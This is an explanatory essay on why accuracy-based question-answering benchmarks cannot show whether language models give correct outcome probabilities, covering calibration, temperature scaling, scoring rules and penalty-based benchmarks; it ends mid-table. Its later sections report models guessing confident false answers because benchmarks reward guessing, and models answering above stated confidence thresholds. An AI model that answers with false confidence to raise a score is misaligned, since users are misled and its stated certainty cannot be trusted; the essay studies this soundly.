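# Why accuracy-based question-answering benchmarks cannot show whether a language model quantifies outcome uncertainty

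## What does it mean for a language model to quantify outcome uncertainty?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Researchers commonly judge such models by asking them questions and counting the right answers. The question "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, and a good reply gives Paris a probability very close to 1. A researcher could instead ask whether a 50-year-old man who filled in a US census survey in 2018 had earned more than $50,000 in the past year, given a few of his survey answers. Some men who fit this description had and others had not, so nobody can be sure from those answers alone. The best reply is the share of such men who earned more than $50,000.

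Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a set of tests from questions of this second kind. They use the term risk score for the probability a model assigns to an outcome, given a description of the case. A model quantifies outcome uncertainty well when its risk scores agree with how often the outcome occurs.

### From a prompt to a probability

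A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing software runs a model. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. These probabilities are P(next token | all tokens so far). To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

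A multiple-choice benchmark needs only one such step. The prompt for the census question lists "A: Below $50,000" and "B: Above $50,000" and ends with the word "Answer:". Suppose the model gives the token B a probability of 0.54, the token A 0.36, and all other tokens together 0.10 (these figures are invented). The evaluator takes B as the model's answer because it is the more likely of the two letters, and checks it against the answer key. Some benchmarks instead compare the full text of the options by adding up the log probabilities of each option's tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so longer options tend to score lower unless the evaluator corrects for length. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most likely answer matches the recorded label, so it uses only one result of this calculation, which option ranked first.

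Cruz and colleagues calculate a score by dividing the probability of the letter that stands for the outcome by the total for both letters, here 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Models also tend to favour an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers ask with the options in both orders and average the scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a similar division, which removes the probability that a model assigns to spaces, punctuation and the opening words of a sentence. It also warns that if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as recent models often do, the probabilities at the first token do not measure how probable its final answer is.

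Outside researchers often cannot get the answer-token probability, which is the probability a model gives to a letter such as A or B. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, could obtain the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models it used did not offer this function. Researchers can instead ask the model to write a probability as a number, but this verbalised probability comes from a different prompt and may not match the answer-token probability.

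The evaluation method depends partly on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given the question about the capital of France, it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Developers therefore train most models further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on human judgements of which answers are better. The resulting instruction-tuned models reply to the question. According to Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on this later training, the standard way to test base models is to compare the probabilities of the options. For models with later training, the standard since about 2024 has been to let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it, so the evaluator never sees a probability.

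### Outcome uncertainty and model uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two main kinds of uncertainty with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. A dictionary settles the second question (it means head), but no available source of information settles the first.

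The coin illustrates outcome uncertainty, also called aleatoric or data uncertainty, because the information given does not determine the outcome. The Swahili word illustrates model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. The question has a settled answer, but the person or model lacks the knowledge to be sure of it.

The census question involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knows the American income distribution perfectly can't be sure what the man earns. But the share of 50-year-old men who earn over $50,000 is a fact, which a model may estimate well or poorly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess based on little data.

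A single probability does not distinguish these situations. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has a bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The right probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, because the second coin's possible biases average to one half. So a risk score of 0.5 may reflect good knowledge of an evenly split population or no knowledge at all, and finding out which requires many cases with known outcomes.

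Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, put the split into a formula. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. Then

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The left side, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(answer) when the answers follow p\*. The entropy H(p\*) depends only on the true distribution and measures outcome uncertainty. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Suppose 60% of the men who fit the description earn over $50,000, and the model assigns that outcome a probability of 90%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.673 and the divergence is 0.311, for a total of 0.984. A better model could remove the 0.311 but not the 0.673, which would remain as long as the description stayed the same.

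Tomov and colleagues call the second term epistemic uncertainty, though it perhaps measures error more than doubt. A model that outputs 90% without expressing any doubt about that figure can still have a large divergence from p\*, and nobody can compute the divergence without knowing p\*.

Researchers disagree about how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that some of them contradict each other even on toy problems. For example, a learner might have worked out that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such confusion to the vocabulary, because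 two terms are too few for all the quantities that researchers want to discuss.

The common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce is also inaccurate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data one collects from the setting where the model is used, though a single observation of another type removes it. Whether one can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on what data one can collect.

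A question-answering test avoids most of this dispute because the prompt fixes what information the model has. Outcome uncertainty is then the uncertainty that would remain for a reader who knew the population perfectly but saw only the prompt. The boundary would move if the model could ask the man about his job, and Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the two-way split no longer suits chatbots that can ask such follow-up questions. Standard multiple-choice tests do not allow follow-up questions.

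### The true probability depends on the description

X is the description of a case and Y is its outcome, with Y = 1 if the person earns more than $50,000 and Y = 0 if not. The true conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the share of cases with Y = 1 among all cases in the population that have description x.

This share changes as the description becomes more detailed. In the census sample that Cruz and colleagues used, which covers employed US residents over 16, 37% earned more than $50,000, so 0.37 is the right probability for someone about whom the prompt gives no further facts. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 men aged 50 earn more than $50,000. Given only age and sex, the probability is 0.6. Suppose also that 250 of the men are managers, and that 225 of the managers and 375 of the other 750 men earn more than $50,000. Once the prompt mentions occupation,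 the probability is 0.9 for a manager and 0.5 for anyone else. Each of these probabilities is correct for its own description. If the prompt included the man's tax return, the probability would be 0 or 1.

An extra fact can make a particular case less certain, as it does for the men who are not managers, but it cannot increase outcome uncertainty on average. Measured by p(1 − p), outcome uncertainty is 0.24 before the prompt mentions occupation and averages 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.21 afterwards. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a longer description can raise model uncertainty at the same time, because the model has more to learn and fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

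The population matters as much as the facts about the person. A salary of $50,000 means something different in the United States in 2018 than in another country or decade. Cruz and colleagues therefore open each prompt by stating that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018. Without such a line, the model would have no definite share to match, because one set of scores cannot generally fit several populations at once.

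### Realisable and unrealisable tasks

The question about France belongs to a realisable task, where each input has one correct label. P(Y = 1 | X = x) is then always 0 or 1, and perfect accuracy is possible in principle. In an unrealisable task, identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two men can give the same answers on the census form and earn very different amounts, but a predictor given only the form must make the same prediction for both.

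This usage of "realisable" comes from the literature on benchmarks, and learning theory uses the word somewhat differently. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the simplest theoretical setting, in which a fixed function c gives every input x the label y = c(x). Theorists also specify a class of permitted predictors, and they call the problem realisable when at least one predictor in the class makes no errors (*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, 2024). A problem can therefore be unrealisable even though every input has one correct label. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no facts holds, and the class contains only straight-line boundaries. No straight line separates the positive cases from the negative ones, so the problem is unrealisable for that class, but a benchmark designer would still call it realisable. Conversely,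 if some permitted predictor is always right, identical inputs cannot have different labels, apart from inputs that occur with probability zero.

Mistakes in an answer key are separate from outcome uncertainty, because the question still has a settled answer. Lambert cites an item in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists expect to be a solid. Such an item lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

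Some questions have several good answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of which medication someone should take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin is one of several plausible answers. They contrast this with the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, where the answer is insulin. They count the uncertainty about the medication as aleatoric too, but several drugs may be suitable, whereas the man's income in the census question falls on one side of $50,000 or the other. They observe that researchers have tested methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty almost exclusively on questions like the one about insulin.

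### Calibration

To check a probability of 0.7, an evaluator has to collect all the cases to which the model gave 0.7 and count how many turned out positive, because one person's income can't show whether the probability was right. Suppose a model gives ten people a risk score of 0.7 for earning more than $50,000. If seven of them do, the scores fit the outcomes. If only four do, the scores look too high.

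Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Let f(x) be the model's risk score for the description x. The model is calibrated over a population if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r

for every score r that it gives with positive probability. The condition concerns the whole population, and ten cases are only a rough guide to it. Even when each of ten people has exactly a 0.7 chance, the count comes out at seven only about 27% of the time. In practice researchers need many cases, which they usually group by score before they compare scores with outcomes.

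Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. Under Cruz and colleagues' definition, a model that gave 0.37 to everyone in the census sample would be calibrated, even though its scores would not distinguish one person from another. In the example of the 1,000 men, a model that gives everyone 0.6 is calibrated, and so is a model that gives managers 0.9 and the rest 0.5, but the second makes better use of the facts. A model that matches P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every description is always calibrated, but a model can be calibrated without matching it.

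An accuracy-based question-answering benchmark can fail to measure this for two separate reasons. First, accuracy ignores the probabilities, so a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Second, when each question has a single right answer, there is no true probability between 0 and 1 for the model to match. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A score that uses the probabilities still wouldn't test outcome uncertainty on questions about capitals, and accuracy would still ignore the probabilities on the census questions.

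## What does an accuracy score leave out?

When a question has two possible outcomes, "yes" (Y = 1) and "no" (Y = 0), a model's most likely answer is "yes" if its risk score f(x) is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below. Accuracy depends only on whether that answer is correct, so it doesn't change when the scores change, as long as each score stays on the same side of 0.5.

If two models' scores always fall on the same side of 0.5 as each other, the models will have the same accuracy whatever the labels are, and adding more questions won't tell them apart.

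### Three forecasters with the same accuracy

Take an event with a true chance of 0.7, and three forecasters who report 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99. All three answer "yes", and all three are right whenever the event happens, so each has an expected accuracy of 0.7. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, then

expected accuracy = p if q > 0.5, and 1 − p if q < 0.5.

A fourth forecaster who reports 0.49 would answer "no" and have an expected accuracy of 0.3. Lowering the report from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore reduces expected accuracy by 40 percentage points, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 has no effect on expected accuracy.

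No forecaster can achieve an accuracy above 0.7 here without more information. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines this ceiling, the Bayes accuracy, as the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over all the descriptions in a task. So all three forecasters reach the best possible accuracy, although two of them report the wrong probability. The Brier score and log loss, which depend on the size of the reported probability, would favour the forecaster who reported 0.70.

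### Several options and temperature scaling

With more than two options, the top answer does not need a probability above 0.5. Among four options, any probability above 0.25 can be enough. The rest of the argument still holds, because accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability.

Temperature scaling is a convenient way to see how much room this leaves. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that one can get the same result from the probabilities alone, by raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by the total. Here is what happens to an invented model that starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10:

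| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, and softmax gives larger logits larger probabilities, so A is the most probable answer at every temperature. As T grows, all four probabilities approach 0.25, and as T shrinks towards zero, A's probability approaches 1. Accuracy is the same across this whole range of confidence. The three forecasters could be one model at three temperatures. If it gives 0.70 at T = 1, it gives about 0.99 at T = 0.18 and about 0.51 at T = 21.

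Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a model's answers. Many adjustments outside the linear family can also leave the answers unchanged. For example, using a different temperature for each question, or shuffling the probabilities of B, C and D when A has the highest probability, would not change accuracy.

Engineers use temperature scaling to correct a network's overconfidence without changing its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed this use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They chose T using labelled examples kept out of training, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar confidence. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, the ECE fell from 16.53%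 to 1.26%, but the network's predictions stayed the same, so its accuracy score did not reflect the improvement.

Recent language models can also become better calibrated without changing their answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models can tell if one variable directly causes another, then rescaled the saved logits for "Yes" and "No". Higher temperatures improved Gemma-31B's calibration without changing any predicted label. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, reports that all the fitted temperatures were above 1, a sign of overconfidence, and that correcting this overconfidence did not change the rates of false alarms or misses.

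Training can improve a model's accuracy while making its probabilities worse. Guo and colleagues found that late in one network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse.

### Accuracy as a scoring rule

Statisticians have a precise vocabulary for this weakness. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reward S(q, y) that depends on the reported probability q and the outcome y. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, set out the theory of such rules, which they had first issued as a technical report in 2005. If the true chance is p, the expected reward for reporting q is

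S(q, p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if the truth is always among the best reports, so that S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every q and p. It is strictly proper if the truth is the only best report, so that the two sides are equal only when q = p.

Accuracy corresponds to what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score. A forecaster scores 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens and 0 if it does not. Outcomes that tie for the highest probability split the point equally. (The 0-1 loss is 1 minus this score.) When an event has probability p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 for any report above 0.5, 0.5 for a report of exactly 0.5, and 0.3 for any report below 0.5. The rule is proper because reporting the true probability maximizes the expected score, but it is not strictly proper because other reports, such as 0.51 and 0.99, also reach that maximum.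 When p = 0.5, as in a coin toss, every report from 0 to 1 has the same expected score.

The zero-one score is proper because a forecaster cannot gain by misreporting their beliefs, though they also lose nothing as long as the top answer stays the same. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) points out that some critics are wrong to call the score improper, but acknowledges that it has serious limitations.

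The score does encourage a model to correctly report the mode, the most likely outcome. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) points out that, with any number of options, a forecaster who wants to maximize expected accuracy needs to know which option is most likely but nothing else about the distribution.

The missing facts matter to anyone who has to act on a probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of scores, one for each threshold between 0 and 1 at which a decision maker might act. The zero-one score is the one with a threshold of 0.5, which suits someone for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed event. But suppose a lender loses 9 units on a loan that the borrower fails to repay, and forgoes 1 unit by turning away a borrower who would have repaid. This lender should lend only if the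 chance of repayment is above 0.9. If the true chance is 0.7, a lender who trusts a report of 0.99 will make the loan, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. A lender who trusts a report of 0.51 or 0.70 will refuse, at an expected cost of 0.7. All three reports have equal accuracy, but the report of 0.99 leads to nearly four times the expected loss.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also give a real example of nearly equal accuracy in solar flare forecasts. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency were wrong 27.3% of the time, and those from Trinity College Dublin were wrong 27.5% of the time. But the Korean agency, unlike Trinity, had at least once assigned a probability of zero to an event that then happened.

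### If the model samples its answer

All of this assumes that the evaluator takes the model's most likely answer. When the model writes a reply instead, the software may draw it at random from the model's distribution. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q then answers "yes" only that often, and its expected accuracy becomes

q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p).

This quantity depends on q, so the three forecasters would no longer tie if they drew their answers at random in this way. Their expected accuracies would be 0.504 for the report of 0.51, 0.580 for 0.70 and 0.696 for 0.99. The most overconfident forecaster would score highest, and a report of 1 would score higher still. The formula is the complement of a score that Brehmer and Gneiting show to be improper, because the best report is 1 whenever the true chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Sampling therefore makes accuracy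 sensitive to the reported probabilities but penalises truthful reporting.

### What a low accuracy can reveal

Errors in the probabilities affect accuracy only when they move a score across 0.5. Suppose half the people in a population have a true chance of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A model that reports these chances answers "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second, and its expected accuracy is 0.8. A second model reports 0.95 and 0.60, respectively. It still ranks the two groups correctly, so its AUC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half) is 0.8, the same as the first model's. But both of its scores are above 0.5, so it answers "yes" for everyone and its expected accuracy is only 0.5.

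Among the models Cruz and colleagues tested on the census income question, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, was an extreme case. Its AUC was 0.84, so its scores contained a good deal of information about who earned more than $50,000. But its accuracy was only 0.37, because it gave everyone a high score and so predicted that everyone earned more than $50,000, when only 37% did. Predicting that nobody did would have given an accuracy of 0.63.

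An evaluator who saw that accuracy would know that something was wrong, but would not know what the probabilities were. The reason is clearest from the size of the drop. For a description with true chance p, a score on the wrong side of 0.5 earns the smaller of p and 1 − p instead of the larger, a loss of |2p − 1|. Hence

Suppose each question has two possible outcomes, and p is the true probability of one of them. A model has the highest possible expected accuracy, called Bayes accuracy, if its probability for that outcome is always on the same side of 0.5 as p. Each case on the wrong side lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, averaged over all cases. An accuracy score therefore leaves out how close the model's probability is to p, beyond whether the two are on the same side of 0.5.

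In the example, the model's score is on the wrong side of 0.5 for the group with a true chance of 0.2. That group makes up half the population and loses |0.4 − 1| = 0.6 per case, which gives the drop of 0.3. The model's score affects this formula only by being above or below 0.5, so reports of 0.99 and 0.51 would produce the same drop. Reports of 0.40 and 0.10 would too, although they err in the opposite direction and lead to "no" for everyone, as would reports of 0.60 and 0.90, which put the groups in the wrong order. In the census test, the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B both had an accuracy of 0.37, but the base version's ECE was 0.24 and the tuned version's was 0.61.

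On real data, evaluators usually don't know the Bayes accuracy either, so they can't tell how large the drop is. An accuracy of 0.7 is the best possible for the event that the three forecasters faced, but poor for a task where 0.95 is achievable. A high accuracy can be hard to interpret too. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives the example of an event that happens 95% of the time, where a model that always predicts the event has an accuracy of 0.95 but doesn't distinguish between cases.

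### Accuracy as a test of knowledge

A benchmark designer could fairly reply that accuracy tests were built to measure knowledge, not uncertainty. When a question asks for the capital of France, the evaluator wants to know whether the model ranks Paris first, and accuracy measures this directly. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* also lists as an advantage that accuracy is easy to explain to people outside the field. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model may still answer test questions well.

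This defence seems right within its scope. The mistake is to treat accuracy scores as evidence of how well a model quantifies uncertainty. A lender would make this mistake by picking the model at the top of an accuracy leaderboard and using its probabilities to price loans. The leaderboard gives the lender no reason to expect that events the model assigns a probability of 0.9 will happen about nine times in ten.

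There is limited evidence that accuracy can serve as a rough proxy for calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated probabilities of 15 models on 200 questions and found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models did not always do better than older ones, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated probabilities. Researchers have to measure calibration separately to find out how closely accuracy and calibration are related.

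Cruz and colleagues argue that when outcomes are uncertain, the right degree of uncertainty is itself knowledge about the population. Accuracy tests only part of that knowledge. It can show whether a model has learned that most men of a certain age and occupation earn more than $50,000, but not whether the model puts that share at 51% or 99%.

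## Would penalising wrong answers be enough?

On most question-answering benchmarks, a model gets the same score for replying "I don't know" as for answering wrongly. Subtracting points for wrong answers could fix this, because a model with little confidence would then score higher by declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), then revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

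"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines hallucinations as plausible, confident falsehoods. In one example, Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They trace some of these errors to the first stage of training, which tends to make models calibrated, but they propose changing the benchmarks that developers use after that stage.

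### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns 1 point and any other reply earns 0, someone who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can expect 1/365 of a point from guessing one of 365 dates, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes.

The proof is short. Take a question with n possible answers, at least one of which is correct. The test-taker gives each answer r some probability of being correct. Since at least one of them must be, these probabilities add up to at least 1:

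Σ P(r is correct) ≥ 1.

So at least one answer has a probability of 1/n or more. An answer's expected score equals its probability of being correct, so this answer's expected score is above 0. Abstaining always scores 0.

The proof doesn't require the beliefs to be accurate. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still faces the same choice.

Penalising wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

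The proof shows which replies maximise a score, but developers don't have to train for that score. Kalai and colleagues argue that in practice they do, because benchmark results influence their choice of data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but the pressure to score well can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of these questions and lost accuracy by doing so.

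### How popular benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to find out how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten mark each reply (or each part of it) as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

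The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So "I don't know" can earn partial credit, but probably less than a partly invented answer.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample, which the researchers chose for their influence. HELM's wider collection includes tests that treat uncertainty differently. In one of them, a test of social bias, a question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing. The model must say who probably planted the bomb, and the listed correct answer is "I don't know".

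Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero. The objection is fair if the aim is to stop models from giving people false answers, but zero is the correct score for that model when testing whether its probabilities are right.

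### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence is above a stated target t. The instruction also includes the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake.

The size of the deduction follows from a short calculation. If a model's answer has probability c of being correct and a mistake costs L points, the expected score for answering is

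c − (1 − c) · L.

The expected score is above 0, the score for abstaining, when c > L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) = t gives L = t/(1 − t), the penalty that puts the break-even point at t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 version prints 2 for t = 0.75, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 would make it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above two thirds.) At t = 0 there is no penalty and the score is ordinary accuracy.

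Examiners can get the same effect by rewarding abstention, giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so for any given t both schemes rank models in the same order.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question itself. They also want developers of the main benchmarks to adopt it, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many scores that reward guessing.

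Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question because the right level of caution depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, its size partly decides which model wins, since a penalty of 9 favours a cautious model and a penalty of 0 favours a bold one. If the penalty is stated, one model can be the best at every setting by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it from right and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a probability.

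### The experiment in *Nature*

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if not. They tested whether each kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

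They ran this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models. The table gives average scores, first without the method and then with it. With a penalty of 0, the score is plain accuracy.

| Model | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
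| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With closed rubrics, the method lowered every model's accuracy. It reduced the share of questions GPT-5 answered wrongly from 44% to 14%, but it also lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might reject the method. With open rubrics, the method improved every score.

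Part of that contrast comes from a change in the method. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains in the third column and the losses in the first therefore come from different procedures. The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to favour the method even when the models were not told about the penalty.

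An open rubric most clearly affects how the models behave. Without the method, stating the penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, and inviting guesses raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose in the same way, from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

The models did not adjust enough, though. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the method all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers were correct, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. This is good evidence of overconfidence, and plain accuracy could not have provided it.

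Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect everyday use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. They also note that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave out phrases such as "I would guess".

### A benchmark that subtracts points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run a benchmark with such a penalty since November 2025. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous questions so that each has a single correct answer. For example, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

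The main score is

100 · (correct − incorrect) / (all questions).

Partly correct answers and abstentions score 0. An error loses 1 point, which puts the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, the instructions tell models to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but don't state the 50% threshold. A model could reasonably take "confident" to mean 90%.

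Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more accurate, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, for a score of about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

Scores have risen a long way since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partly correct answers on about 9%. So it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025. The two sets of questions differ, but the comparison suggests that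 the leading score rose because models know more, not because they have become better at declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis reports this share separately as the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate, at 4%, but the very small model LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate with little knowledge, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

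The main score depends on both knowledge and caution, so it can hide overconfidence. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. On average, it would get 69 right and 31 wrong, for a score of 38. Declining the 40 hard questions would have raised its average score to 54, but you can't tell this from the score of 38 alone.

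Researchers also disagree somewhat about which tests should penalise wrong answers. In its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argues for penalties on factual questions but points out that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new code. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to coding tests too. A stated target could accommodate both views, because an evaluator who wants models to attempt tasks they might fail can set it at 0.

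### What several thresholds reveal

A single threshold shows only whether the model acted as if its confidence was above t. Several thresholds narrow this down. Take again the three forecasters who report 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 for an event with a true chance of 0.7, and whom accuracy cannot tell apart. If they follow the instructions, their expected scores with stated targets are:

| Target t | Penalty | Forecaster at 0.51 | Forecaster at 0.70 | Forecaster at 0.99 |
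|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 (abstains) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 (abstains) | 0 (abstains) | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 (abstains) | 0 (abstains) | −2.00 |

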